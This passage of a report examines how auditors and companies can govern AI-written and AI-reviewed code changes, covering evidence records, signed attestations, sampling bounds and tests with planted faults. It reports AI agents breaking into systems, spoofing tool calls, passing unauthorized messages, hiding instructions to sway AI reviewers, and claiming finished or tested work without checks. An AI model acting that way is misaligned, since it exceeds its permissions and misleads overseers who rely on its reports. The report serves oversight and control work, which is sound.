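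Monperrus largely accepts this. He leaves changes to people when correctness depends on requirements that no agent can access, and he expects developers to spend more of their time writing requirements down. He replies that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are better places than a pull request to settle whether a change fits a system's long-term design. This is a good reply where such reviews take place. Lack of access to requirements also limits human reviewers, since a developer who has never read the loan contracts is no better placed than the model to judge a change that depends on them.

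A second review adds less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. If each misses one faulty change in ten, both will miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they always miss the same faults. Monperrus recognizes this risk when one family of models writes and reviews the code. He proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before sign-off, and using specialized models for security. The differences between model families in the planted-bug experiment give this idea some support, but a company would need to test its own combination. Monperrus also concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of instructions hidden in code to manipulate an AI reviewer.

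Even an agent that misses nothing cannot accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. Monperrus replies that a company can govern an AI reviewer as it governs other automated checks, with people deciding the uncertain and high-risk cases. He would keep human approval for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable, which is compatible with how the audit standards assign accountability. For a listed company, how much code still needs human approval depends largely on how broadly it reads "regulated". The lender could include its entire interest program, or only the parts where a rule requires a named approver, and Monperrus does not say which it should choose.

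### Where human review adds most

Human review is most useful for changes where the reviewer has relevant information that the AI reviewer lacks, or where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. At the lender, these include changes that interpret loan contracts, widen access to customer records, affect several systems at once or alter the approval rules themselves. Human review is least useful for routine changes that have a clear specification and good tests and are easy to reverse.

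The size of a change is a poor guide to this difference. Cloudflare's system gives a change of ten lines or fewer its lightest review unless the change touches security-sensitive files or more than 20 files. A single edited line in the lender's rate table could get that review. The Claude Code team at Anthropic divides its reviews by importance instead. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members said that a code owner always reviews the most critical changes to the product's core by hand, while Claude does the whole review for an increasing share of changes to the "outer layers". When the tool launched, Anthropic had left approval to people.

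The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed every change, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching 100% of the issues there. After an incident, the team adds the responsible change to a set of tests that later versions of the reviewer must pass. Handing over work in this order is sensible, though the 100% can include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

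The company with 40 reviewer-hours could spend 45 minutes on each of its 45 riskiest changes, which takes 33.75 hours. The remaining 6.25 hours would cover 25 more changes at 15 minutes each. Choosing those 25 at random from the other 455 would give the company some chance of discovering that its idea of "risky" is wrong. No person would read the 430 changes left over.

### What a reviewer can truthfully sign

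A reviewer who signs off on one of the 45 riskiest changes can truthfully attest to quite a lot. They might state that they compared the new payment order with the loan contract, calculated three loans by hand, and confirmed that the author had fixed two faults an AI reviewer reported, but did not read the test code. Reviewers already seem to regard their own reasoning as important evidence. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% counted working through the critical cases themselves as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one.

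The answers from Bashi AI's engineers suggest that few reviewers could honestly sign a statement that they understood every line. A statement limited to what each person checked is more useful to an auditor because someone can test it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) make such a statement about their own paper, *More Effort or a Different Model?*, which studies how AI reviewers handle plausible but wrong code. They disclose that an AI agent computed the statistics and drafted the text, that each of them checked 30 of the 90 code samples, and that no person checked one set of the models' classifications. They still take full responsibility for the paper.

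No person read 430 of the changes, so nobody can sign as their reviewer. The owner of the review rule can instead sign a statement that those changes met the conditions for skipping human review, that the AI reviewer examined them, and that the company acted on the AI reviewer's findings.

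## What evidence an AI-generated change must leave

The owner who signs for the 430 changes that nobody read asserts that each change met the conditions for skipping human review, that the AI reviewer examined it, and that the company acted on the findings. The auditor has no human author or reviewer to question, so must rely on the records. Some kinds of record are much better evidence than others.

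### Sufficient, relevant and reliable

The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. An auditor needs less evidence when its quality is good, but can't make up for poor quality by collecting more of the same kind. If an agent can write "all tests pass" without running a test, 500 such summaries are little better as evidence than one.

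Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance and reliability. Relevant evidence bears on the control the auditor is testing, with the right timing and level of detail. A dashboard showing that 98% of last month's tests passed is not relevant to whether the lender tested one particular change before releasing it. In general, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else.

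An agent's description of its own change is weak evidence because the same mistake can affect both the change and the description. If the agent misread a loan contract, for example, its summary will probably say that the change follows the contract. A developer's account of her own work has the same weakness. A testing platform's log is better evidence, provided that the agent can't edit the log or the platform's settings. When two sources disagree, such as when the agent reported a passing test but the platform has no record of a run, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the conflict.

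The company itself produces most records of an AI-generated change, so the auditor must test whether those records are accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep them that way. The auditor must also judge whether the records are detailed enough.

### The PCAOB's amendments on electronic information

In June 2024 the PCAOB amended AS 1105 and a related standard to address "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyze electronic information. The SEC approved the amendments that August. They apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so calendar-year companies are now in their first year under them. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB had found auditors who did not properly evaluate whether information from companies was relevant and reliable. The amendments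 bind auditors rather than companies and do not specifically address AI, but they give auditors more reason to ask where an electronic record came from and who could have altered it.

A new paragraph, .10A, covers information that a company receives from outside and passes to the auditor electronically. The auditor must understand the source and what the company did with the information, then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it. Deleting an entry or altering an amount could make the information unreliable, but converting dates from the European to the US format would not.

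Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), however, the PCAOB will not object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is at most a remote possibility of a modification that would make the information unreliable. In the PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), invoices for many small expenses, which the company files as it received them, need no separate test. A bank's feed of customer payments does need one, because the company converts the feed for its accounting system. The auditor can compare some of the payments with bank statements or test the controls over the feed.

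The same reasoning applies to software changes, although none of the examples involves them. The lender might download a usage log from its model supplier, load it into a database and give the auditor an extract to prove which model version wrote a change. Like the bank feed, the extract is outside information that the company has processed, and the auditor could compare it with the supplier's copy. Pull requests are harder to classify because another company hosts them but the lender's staff and agents supply the contents. An auditor would probably treat them as the lender's own information and ask who could edit or delete them.

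### What the auditor must be able to reconstruct

The record of an AI-generated change should let someone who wasn't there establish:

- who requested the change, what they requested and what authority they had;
- which agent wrote it, on which model version, and with what instructions and tools;
- the exact version of the code that the team tested;
- what the tests and reviews found, including failures and what the team did about them;
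- who decided to accept the change, or whose rule allowed software to accept it;
- which version went live, and when.

Auditors already ask for nearly all of this when people write the code. The item about the agent is new. It matters less when a competent person has reviewed the change, because anyone can read and test the finished code without knowing the prompt. It matters more when the company later learns that a model version was faulty or a tool was compromised, and has to find every change affected.

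Companies can record the exact version with a hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. In practice, any edit produces a different hash. If the records of the test, the approval and the deployment all contain the same hash, the tested version is the one that went live. The decision is harder to record automatically, and it was the item missing at Bashi AI.

### What happened and why

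A log of an agent's actions might show that it opened a contract at 8:51, edited a file and ran a command. An explanation gives reasons for those steps. Session transcripts often mix the two, because many agents write out their reasoning as they work.

The reasons a model gives for an edit are generated text and may not match what led to it. An auditor can still use them as leads. If the agent wrote in March that the loan contract puts fees before interest, the auditor can read the contract and check the log to see whether the agent ever opened it. Reasons recorded at the time of the edit are also better evidence than an account the model generates months later.

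The rule that inquiry alone is never sufficient doesn't mention models, but it would be odd to accept an unsupported answer from a model and not from an employee. COSO likewise advises companies to treat generative AI outputs as claims that need validation. A model's reasons can therefore help show what the agent considered, but they can't show that the change was correct or why the company accepted it. The reason for accepting it has to come from whoever made that decision.

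Even the log of actions may be unreliable. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If a transcript says that a test ran, an auditor should therefore look for the run in the testing platform's own records.

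### in-toto and SLSA

Software companies already use signed statements, called attestations, to show where a program came from. The in-toto method, published in 2019, treats software production as a series of expected steps, such as compiling and packaging. Each step leaves a signed record, so a customer can check that the program they received came from those steps. A later in-toto specification gave the records a common form. Each statement identifies its subject, such as a file with a particular hash, then gives the type of claim and the claim itself.

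SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses that form for build provenance, which records how a build service turned source code into a finished program. The lender could use this record to show that the interest program on its live system came from an approved commit and its own build service rather than a developer's laptop. But the builder it names is normally a build service, and the record doesn't show who wanted the change, whether an agent wrote it, or why the lender accepted it.

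### Replacing the author who could be questioned

Kainan and Hershman try to connect the finished commit to the agent sessions behind it. Because an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to question, they propose two replacements for the human author: a signed record of what the agent did, which they call agentic process evidence, and a named owner who can answer for it. The system would work as follows:

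1. Software attached to the agent's working environment captures each session, including the prompts, stated reasoning, tool calls, results and replies.
2. When the commit exists, the software computes a hash of each session log and signs an in-toto statement that links those logs to the commit.
3. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
4. Before the change is merged or deployed, a gate verifies the signature and the hashes and applies the company's rules. It blocks any change whose record is missing or invalid.

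GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so a check that finds no evidence must report a failure.

Every statement must give the owner, the agent's software environment, the result, and the start and end times. The format can also record separately the model the company requested and the dated version that ran. However, the model and the instructions are optional fields, and test results have no field of their own. A result of "COMPLETED" means only that the agent's process finished, not that the code works. The lender would have to make the model version mandatory and add the test results.

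The paper includes two invented records of the same change to an ordering service, one made by a developer called Ada working with an agent over three sessions, and the other by an agent working alone. Both records name Ada as the owner. The first also lists her as the reviewer, so a gate that checked only whether the reviewer field was filled would let her review her own work. The second lists no reviewer, so a rule requiring one would block that change. An auditor who wanted evidence of independent review would need a rule that the owner and the reviewer be different people, and a separate record of the review.

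Kainan and Hershman say a signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true or that the software captured every session. The paper's sample log is an unintended example. The hash it gives for the file the agent wrote is that of an empty file, presumably a placeholder, but a signature over the log would still verify.

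The design also depends on keeping the logs and signing keys where the agent cannot access them. In the OpenAI incident, agents exchanged unauthorized messages through an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's storage product, and the paper's examples store session logs in the same product. A company that lets agents use such a product for their work would have to block their access to the part that stores their session logs.

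A second model can also read the logs and sign a verdict on whether the agent followed the company's written guidelines. That verdict is another AI output, so it needs its own evidence. The paper reports no results from actual use, so it does not show how often the system would miss or misjudge a session.

### Claims and proof in 45 sessions

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) presents a design for recording agents' work and checking what agents claim about it. Khan and K S, who work at Intel, tested a prototype on 45 sessions that Khan had with Copilot's coding agent between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and the agent edited code in 893 of them.

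The prototype treats an agent's report that it has finished as a claim and looks for a check after the agent's last edit, such as a test, a build or a run of the changed program. Its rules found no such check in 224 of the 893 episodes, or 25.1%. Khan inspected 60 of the labels and found that 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" labels were correct. Adjusting for these errors gives an estimate of 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. An early version of the rules had put the share at 42.1% because it overlooked informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agent's checks, and the agent most often ran the program it had edited.

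The agent's to-do lists were even less reliable. It marked 322 items complete after editing files for them, but in 186 cases (57.8%) it ran no check between editing the files and marking the item complete.

The study covers one developer and one product, and that developer also judged the prototype's accuracy. The figures could be too high or too low, because the prototype counts a check even if it failed but misses tests that Khan ran by hand outside the agent. An episode is also not a released change, and later prompts, automated tests before a merge, or a reviewer may check the same code. The study therefore doesn't show that a quarter of AI-generated changes reach customers unchecked. The finding is still enough to rule out an agent's "done" as evidence that anyone tested the change.

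Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 never succeeded, so a log that records requests without their outcomes would include edits that never happened. A company also has to trace files to find every session behind a change. The median gap between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days, and a rule that linked two sessions when the second started within ten minutes of the first one ending found only 6 of the 24 pairs that shared files.

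### How much to document

For uses of AI with significant impact, COSO calls for an AI "bill of materials" with enough information to support an investigation or audit. Its examples are logs of prompts, outputs and system messages, along with the model version, parameters and plugins. A software bill of materials normally lists a program's components, but COSO's version is closer to a history of how the AI produced its output. That history is more useful here because an auditor can't tell from a model's name what it was asked to do.

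COSO says documentation should be in proportion to a use's significance and regulatory exposure, and sufficient to show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. In COSO's words, "The goal is traceability, not paperwork". The pull request, the automated check and the rule that let the change through would probably be enough for a spelling correction on the lender's help page.

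Under the guidance, a company should document more when management relies on an AI system's output as part of its evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. The company should record the prompt, configuration and model version, how it chose any samples, and how it resolved exceptions. Less documentation may be enough if the control's owner repeats the AI's work on all or some of the items.

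Each of the 430 unread changes may be trivial, but if they fall under a financial control and the AI reviewer's verdict is the only review, the company relies on that verdict. It therefore needs to keep the reviewer's instructions and model version. These are usually the same for every change on a given day, so the company can store them once and have each record refer to them.

### Retention, tampering, privacy and cost

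COSO calls for companies to retain sufficient evidence but sets no period. If a change goes live in early January and the auditor finishes testing the following February, the records must last at least 13 months to be available throughout testing. The transcripts at Bashi AI, which lasted about 30 days, would have been gone by then. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Six months is also too short for an annual audit. Kainan and Hershman point out that the duty does not automatically extend to a tool that helped develop another product.

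Soei stores a hash of the previous entry in each new log entry, so altering an entry breaks the chain from that point on and reveals the tampering. When Khan and K S changed an entry in the middle of the log, the software detected the change. But someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside that person's control, such as the internal audit team. Neither a chain nor a signature stops anyone from deleting a log. An auditor can find missing records by starting from the changes on the live system and looking for the record of each.

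A full transcript can be a security risk. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. The agent had often repeated them in its own messages and commands. Soei avoids this problem by storing no prompts, messages or file contents, and a search of its log found no credentials. But an auditor can't learn the agent's instructions from such a log. A sensible compromise is to keep the stripped-down log for every change and full transcripts only for significant ones, with credentials removed and access restricted. If privacy law later forces the company to delete a transcript, it may still be able to keep the signed statement, but it can't recover the transcript's text from the hash.

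Storage costs very little. Soei's log took up 15.2 megabytes for more than five months of one developer's work, compared with 76.1 megabytes for the raw transcripts. At the same rate, 500 developers would produce about 17 gigabytes of logs or 85 gigabytes of transcripts a year. Either would fit on an ordinary laptop. Connecting every tool that agents use, removing secrets and managing access are likely to cost more.

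### A complete record and a deficient one

Suppose the lender's agent changes the order in which the program applies a payment to fees, interest and principal. The auditor might find either of these records:

| What the auditor needs | Complete record | Deficient record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket from the head of loan accounting, citing the contract clause | Ticket titled "fix payments", opened by the agent |
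| Author | The agent's own account, the dated model version, its instructions and two session logs | A developer's login |
| Version tested | Hash of the final code | None; the last test run came before the last edit |
| Results | The testing platform's log, with one failure and its fix; 20 loans that match hand calculations | The agent's summary: "all tests pass" |
| Decision | A developer's note: compared the code with the clause, checked three loans, did not read the test code | "Approved", from a second employee's account |
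| Deployment | Same hash, released after the approval | A different hash from the approved version |

The code may be correct in both cases. The auditor can fill some of the gaps in the deficient record. The head of loan accounting can confirm whether she wanted the change, and the auditor can compare the approved and deployed versions to see what the agent added after approval. Someone can run the tests again on the deployed code, but a pass would show only that the calculation works now, not that the lender tested it before using it on borrowers' payments.

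The decision is much harder to recover. If the second employee doesn't remember the approval, the auditor may never learn whether a person or an agent gave it. The developer's note in the complete record would have taken a few minutes to write at the time.

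## Testing the system that makes the changes

An auditor can learn a good deal about 40 changes from their complete records, and 40 was a reasonable sample of the 1,400 changes the lender had made since January. Other companies now make changes far faster. Anthropic (2026) reports that it averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day by September. At the September rate, a company would make 1,400 changes in little more than an hour. Instead of sampling changes, an auditor can test the system that writes, reviews and releases them, and then rely on that system for the changes nobody looks at. Auditors have long done this with ordinary programs.

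### Testing a fixed program once

Suppose the lender's payment program blocks any supplier payment that has no matching purchase order. An auditor can enter one payment with a match and one without, and check that the program accepts the first and blocks the second. Testing 60 more of each would add little, because the program applies the same instructions to every payment. If a clerk did the matching, the auditor would need a larger sample, because a clerk may be less careful on some days than on others. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, an automated control therefore generally carries less risk than one that depends on a person, if the IT general controls around it work.

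Benchmarking lets the auditor use that first test as a baseline in later years, as long as the general controls still work and the program hasn't changed. The PCAOB allows this because entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. But the program may depend on data that people can edit, such as the rate table in the PCAOB's example of an interest income calculation. If someone at the lender can alter the table without approval, the program can post the wrong interest even though it hasn't changed.

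AS 2201 sets no date on which a baseline expires. To decide when to retest, the auditor considers factors such as the strength of the company's IT controls and the consequences of an error. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) reports that three years is generally considered appropriate, and that some controls in high-risk areas such as revenue can't be benchmarked. That exception reflects practice more than the text of the standard, since the PCAOB uses interest income, which is a lender's revenue, as an example. A cautious auditor might still retest the lender's interest calculation every year.

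### Why one test isn't enough for a model

Suppose the lender has an AI reviewer that reads each pull request for the interest program and either passes or blocks it. The PCAOB's reason for benchmarking seems to apply, because a model doesn't get tired, but most of the other conditions for benchmarking don't.

A fixed program always gives the same output for the same input. COSO's 2026 guidance describes generative AI as probabilistic, which means an AI reviewer that blocks a faulty change on Monday might pass it on Tuesday. An auditor who tests the reviewer with one faulty change learns only how it responded that time. Some settings reduce this randomness, but real changes are seldom identical, and a renamed variable or an extra comment might alter the decision.

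The auditor must also be able to confirm that the control hasn't changed. For a compiled program, the auditor can check the compilation date. The reviewer's verdict depends on a model, a prompt, any documents the model looks up and perhaps a confidence threshold, and the lender may control only some of these. Benchmarking suits a control better when the auditor can match it to a defined program, but no single program contains the reviewer's rules.

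Models also change much more often than every three years. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) gives the public release dates of Claude models, including new versions of Claude Opus on February 5, April 16, May 28 and July 24. A company that adopted each version on release would have needed a new baseline every six to ten weeks.

The work a reviewer checks may change even if the reviewer does not. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, an AI process estimates unbilled expenses from past invoices. When a supplier moves from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stops recording the expense for the months between invoices. A fixed program can fail in the same way, but someone can read it to find the assumption that no longer holds, which nobody can do with a model.

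The control is also riskier because deciding whether a code change is safe takes far more judgment than matching a payment to a purchase order. Automating the review counts toward lower risk, but the automated reviewer still makes the kind of decision that makes human review risky.

The platform won't merge a change until the reviewer has passed it. This gate is still ordinary software, so an auditor can test it with one blocked change and one passed change, as with the payment program. The gate can even have a baseline. Only the reviewer's verdict needs a different kind of test.

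### COSO's guidance and its limits

COSO's guidance, published in February 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to fit generative AI into COSO's 2013 framework. COSO commissioned it from three accounting professors and two practitioners, one at the audit firm EY and one at Meta. The guidance doesn't amend the framework, so the lender could depart from one of the guidance's suggestions and still have effective internal control. The guidance lists "minimum control expectations", a term that sounds more binding than the guidance is.

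COSO sorts uses of generative AI by what the system does, because product names change too quickly to be useful. There are eight capability types:

| COSO's capability type | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading rates and fees from scanned loan contracts |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting payment files from several banks into one format |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching incoming payments to loans and posting them |
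| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Turning a ticket into code, running the tests and merging the result |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Forecasting loan losses |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scanning each night's postings for anomalies |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarizing new lending rules for the compliance team |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping a developer write code, which the developer then reviews |

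The last row is close to COSO's own example for that type, a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it. None of COSO's examples has an AI reviewing code, so the lender has to decide how to classify its AI reviewer. For monitoring, COSO recommends setting acceptable rates of false alarms and missed problems and testing the system against past cases. For judgment, it recommends qualified reviewers for every material output, which would bring back the human review the lender was trying to reduce. Monitoring seems the better fit, because the reviewer looks for problems in a stream of changes. But the reviewer also makes a decision when its approval releases code, and the lender should be able to explain why no person needs to confirm that decision.

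The guidance also leaves out ordinary IT general controls, including change management for non-AI systems, though COSO notes that companies still need them. The lender's existing change controls therefore cover the release of code that its agent writes, while COSO's guidance covers the agent and the AI reviewer. COSO comes closest to connecting the two when it recommends that automated release processes include "independent validation steps (human or automated)" for AI-related changes. In context, these are probably changes to AI systems rather than all AI-written code. Either way, COSO accepts that an independent automated step can validate a change.

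### When a company relies on an AI reviewer

Under COSO's working definition, which comes from recent discussions among audit and risk professionals, management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as evidence for a financial control. COSO's example is an AI system that matches journal entries to supporting documents. Management relies on the system if it approves the postings using only the system's output, but not if the control's owner repeats the matching on all or some of the items and documents the review.

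Management approves the postings in the first example, so human approval alone doesn't rule out reliance on the AI. The same applies to code: if a developer reads only the AI reviewer's findings before approving a change, the lender relies on the AI, even though a person is recorded as the approver. The lender doesn't rely on the AI if the developer repeats the review by reading the whole change and working through the calculation, treating the AI's comments as hints. The definition doesn't cover a spelling correction on the help page, because that involves no financial control.

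Reviewing a sample is harder to classify. The company that makes 500 changes a day has people read the 45 riskiest and a random 25 of the other 455. Read literally, COSO's example treats a company that repeats the review on a sample as not relying on the AI, and COSO sets no minimum sample size. That may be reasonable for journal entries that resemble each other, but it doesn't suit the 430 unread changes, because a reviewer can't learn what one change does by reading another. The company should treat the 25 as evidence of how well the AI performs, and accept that it still relies on the AI for the 430.

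### What a clean sample can rule out

If a fraction p of all changes are faulty, the chance that n changes drawn at random contain no faults is (1 − p)^n. A clean sample therefore makes large values of p unlikely. Setting the chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 clean items, the bound is about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. The table shows what this means at 30,000 changes a day:

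| Items tested, none faulty | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty changes a day the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4,170 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1,460 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 30 |

The 1,460 is an upper bound based on 60 clean items, not an estimate, and there may be no faulty changes at all. If one of the 60 were faulty, the bound would rise to about 7.7% of changes. Anthropic's 30,000 also seems nearer its peak than its average. Willison describes a chart with about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. At 17,000 a day, the upper bound with 60 clean items would still be about 830 faulty changes.

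The bound hardly depends on how many changes the company makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Sixty clean items support the same percentage at a company with 1,400 changes a year as at one with 30,000 a day, but that percentage can mean many more faults at the second company. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the company, which sells tools for monitoring software, went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, so an auditor who looked only at the failure rate would have seen little difference, even though engineers were dealing with more than twice as many failures.

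Larger samples soon take a lot of expert time. At 15 minutes per review, an expert needs 15 hours for 60 items and about 750 hours for 2,995. However, a company that reviews 25 randomly chosen changes every working day collects 500 reviews in a month. If all 500 changes are clean, the bound falls to 0.6%. The reviews must all cover the same system, so the count restarts when the model changes.

### Testing the reviewer with known faults

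The formula needs a definition of failure. Auditors usually say the control failed if a change has no approval, which anyone can see from the record. An AI reviewer, though, fails when it passes a change it should have blocked, and to find that out, someone competent has to review the change again.

Random samples are also an inefficient way to find such failures. If 1% of the lender's changes are faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none. A reviewer that passed every change would therefore appear to make no errors in more than half of such samples.

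The auditor can learn more by giving the reviewer changes with known faults. COSO lists this kind of performance testing, with test populations chosen to include unusual cases, as one way to obtain evidence about an AI control. If the reviewer catches all 60 planted faults, the formula again gives a bound of 4.9%, but on the share of faulty changes it misses, not on the share of all changes. If 1% of 30,000 daily changes are faulty, a reviewer that misses 4.9% of the faulty ones lets through about 15 a day, compared with 1,460 if the bound applied to all changes.

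This much better figure assumes that the lender knows roughly how many of its changes are faulty before review, and that the planted faults resemble the real ones. Textbook bugs would give little evidence of whether the reviewer notices a change that conflicts with a loan contract, so past incidents make better test cases. The test set should also contain sound changes, because otherwise a reviewer that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

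Planted faults have another advantage when the model changes during the year, because the auditor can run the same 60 faults on every version with little extra effort. If the auditor instead splits a random sample of 60 among three versions, each version gets 20 items and a bound near 14%. With five versions, each gets 12 items and a bound of about 22%.

Reusing the test set makes the test easier to pass. Employees who know the 60 faults may adjust the prompt until the reviewer catches them, without the reviewer getting better at catching other faults. AS 2201 requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, and the same precaution makes sense here. The auditor could hold back half of the faults and write new ones whenever the lender has seen the old ones.

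The auditor's opinion on ICFR concerns a single date, so AS 2201 doesn't require tests of a model version that the lender replaced in August, provided that the new one has run long enough for the auditor to test it. A model change in mid-December would leave very little time to test the version in use at year-end. In the audit of the accounts, however, an auditor who wants to check the interest figures less because the review control worked needs evidence that it worked for the whole period of reliance, including the time when the old version was in use.

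### When one mistake appears in many changes

Mistakes by different developers are often unrelated, but an agent that misinterprets how the lender's contracts define a quarter may repeat the mistake in every change that involves quarterly rates. COSO warns that generative AI can scale errors as easily as quality, and recommends controls that stop small errors from spreading. It gives no data on how often errors cluster, and the rate probably varies widely with the model and the work.

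The effect of clustering depends on how the auditor draws the sample. If the auditor picks each change at random from the full list, the formula still holds for the overall failure rate. The formula does not hold if the auditor saves time by choosing ten tasks and reading six changes from each. In the worst case, the changes within a task are all right or all wrong together, so the auditor has ten independent observations instead of 60, and the bound is about 26%.

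A properly random sample can still miss a serious cluster of errors. Suppose that 30 of a day's 30,000 changes involve quarterly rates and all 30 are wrong. A sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including even one of them. These 30 are only 0.1% of all changes, but they could misstate the interest on an entire loan product. The auditor should therefore divide the changes by the accounts and systems they affect and test the important groups separately. This extends the approach of AS 2201, which already directs auditors toward the accounts where a material misstatement is most likely.

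When faults cluster, finding one can lead to the rest. If the record identifies the model version and the prompt, the lender can search for every other change the same agent made to quarterly rates. An auditor who finds a wrong rate shouldn't treat it as one deviation in 60 until someone has done that search.

### Checking every change

Software can check 30,000 change records as easily as 60. For each change, it can check whether the approver differs from the author, whether the tests passed before release and whether the approved version is the one that went live. Checking every change eliminates sampling error, so even a single unapproved change will show up. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis make this kind of testing easier to fit into an audit. According to the Federal Register (2024), they also emphasize controls over information technology and an appropriate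 level of detail in the evidence. Detail matters because a company-wide pass rate of 99.9% could hide a small team that never has its changes reviewed.

Checking every record can't add information that the records lack. At Bashi AI, a check of every merge would still have counted agents' approvals as the technical lead's. Even a complete set of approvals doesn't show that the code is right. If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of 30,000 daily changes, somebody has to investigate 150 false alarms a day and may stop looking carefully.

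A second AI model could also review the code in every change, and the lender could plant faults to measure how often it catches what the first one misses. A fixed calculation is often a better check. The lender could use a separate program to recalculate the interest on every loan each night and compare the results. This would catch many wrong calculations, whoever wrote the code, but only after the change had gone live and only if the separate program applied the contract terms correctly. COSO recommends comparisons with both other models and fixed benchmark algorithms.

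Running every automated test on every change may take too much computing power, so large companies use software to select the tests that a change could affect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's volume of automated build and test jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that its engineers patched the test selection service three times before they found a lasting solution. At a company that uses such a service, "all tests passed" means that all the selected tests passed. If the service wrongly omits the test for the interest calculation, nothing in the record looks wrong. The auditor should therefore test the selection service too, for example by running the full set of tests on a random sample of changes and looking for failures that the selected tests missed.

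The volume of changes can also affect when tests run. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* that Anthropic's new source control system moved the bottleneck from merging to the builds and tests that must verify each change before it ships. A company in this position may run a few quick tests before merging and the slower ones afterward. An auditor needs to know what happens between merging and release. If the company holds the release until the slower tests pass, it still tests each change before putting it into effect. If merging releases the code automatically, the later tests can only detect a fault that has already reached the live system. AS 2201 allows both preventive and detective controls, but the company must correctly identify which kind each test is, and somebody must act quickly when one fails.

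Merging a change before the slower tests run also means that the approver did not have their results. Those tests may cover a batch of changes, so a failure won't show which change caused it. The lender should record which changes were in the batch, and whether it removed or fixed the faulty one before release.

### Controlling prompts, thresholds and model versions

Each of these tests shows only how the system worked on the day of the test. If anyone can edit the AI reviewer's prompt without approval, the results may be out of date the next day. COSO therefore recommends treating models and their settings as configuration items, subject to the same access restrictions, approvals and change management as other IT systems. These items include less obvious ones, such as the indexes that a model uses to look up documents.

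The lender can give the whole configuration of its AI reviewer a release number. Release 14 might consist of a dated model version, a prompt, a set of coding rules, a list of tools and the threshold for sending a change to a person. Altering any of them creates release 15. Every verdict carries the release number, so the auditor can tell which tests apply to which changes.

Small edits to the reviewer's settings can have large effects. Suppose the reviewer gives each change a confidence score for safety, and the lender sends everything below 95% to a developer. Lowering the threshold to 90% changes one number and no code, but hundreds of changes might then skip human review. In COSO's example of an AI system that posts reconciled transactions automatically, several people must approve a change to the threshold, evidence must be logged, and a sample of results must be checked afterward for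 accuracy. The lender could apply the same rule to its reviewer. COSO also recommends that whoever configures an AI system not approve or review its output, and the lender likewise shouldn't let a team that wants its changes merged faster set the threshold.

Before release 15 goes live, the lender should run it and release 14 on the same planted faults and recent changes, then have someone examine the verdicts that differ. COSO describes a similar comparison for a tool that monitors expenses, with sign-off from the control's owner and the reviewers. A better average score isn't enough. If release 15 catches more faults overall but misses two access-rule faults that release 14 caught, the lender may want to keep sending access-rule changes to people.

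The tools that hold the evidence can also change. Anthropic replaced its code review tool along with its source control system, and seven people completed the migration in five months. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, compares this with a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years, though Google's task was harder. On the chart Willison describes, change requests in the new tool overtook pull requests in mid-June and had almost entirely replaced them by mid-July. If a company under audit made the same switch, a list of its pull requests for the year would omit nearly all changes made after mid-July. The auditor would need a list from each tool and evidence that no change was lost between them, and would have to test the approval gate again in the new tool.

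### When a supplier changes the model

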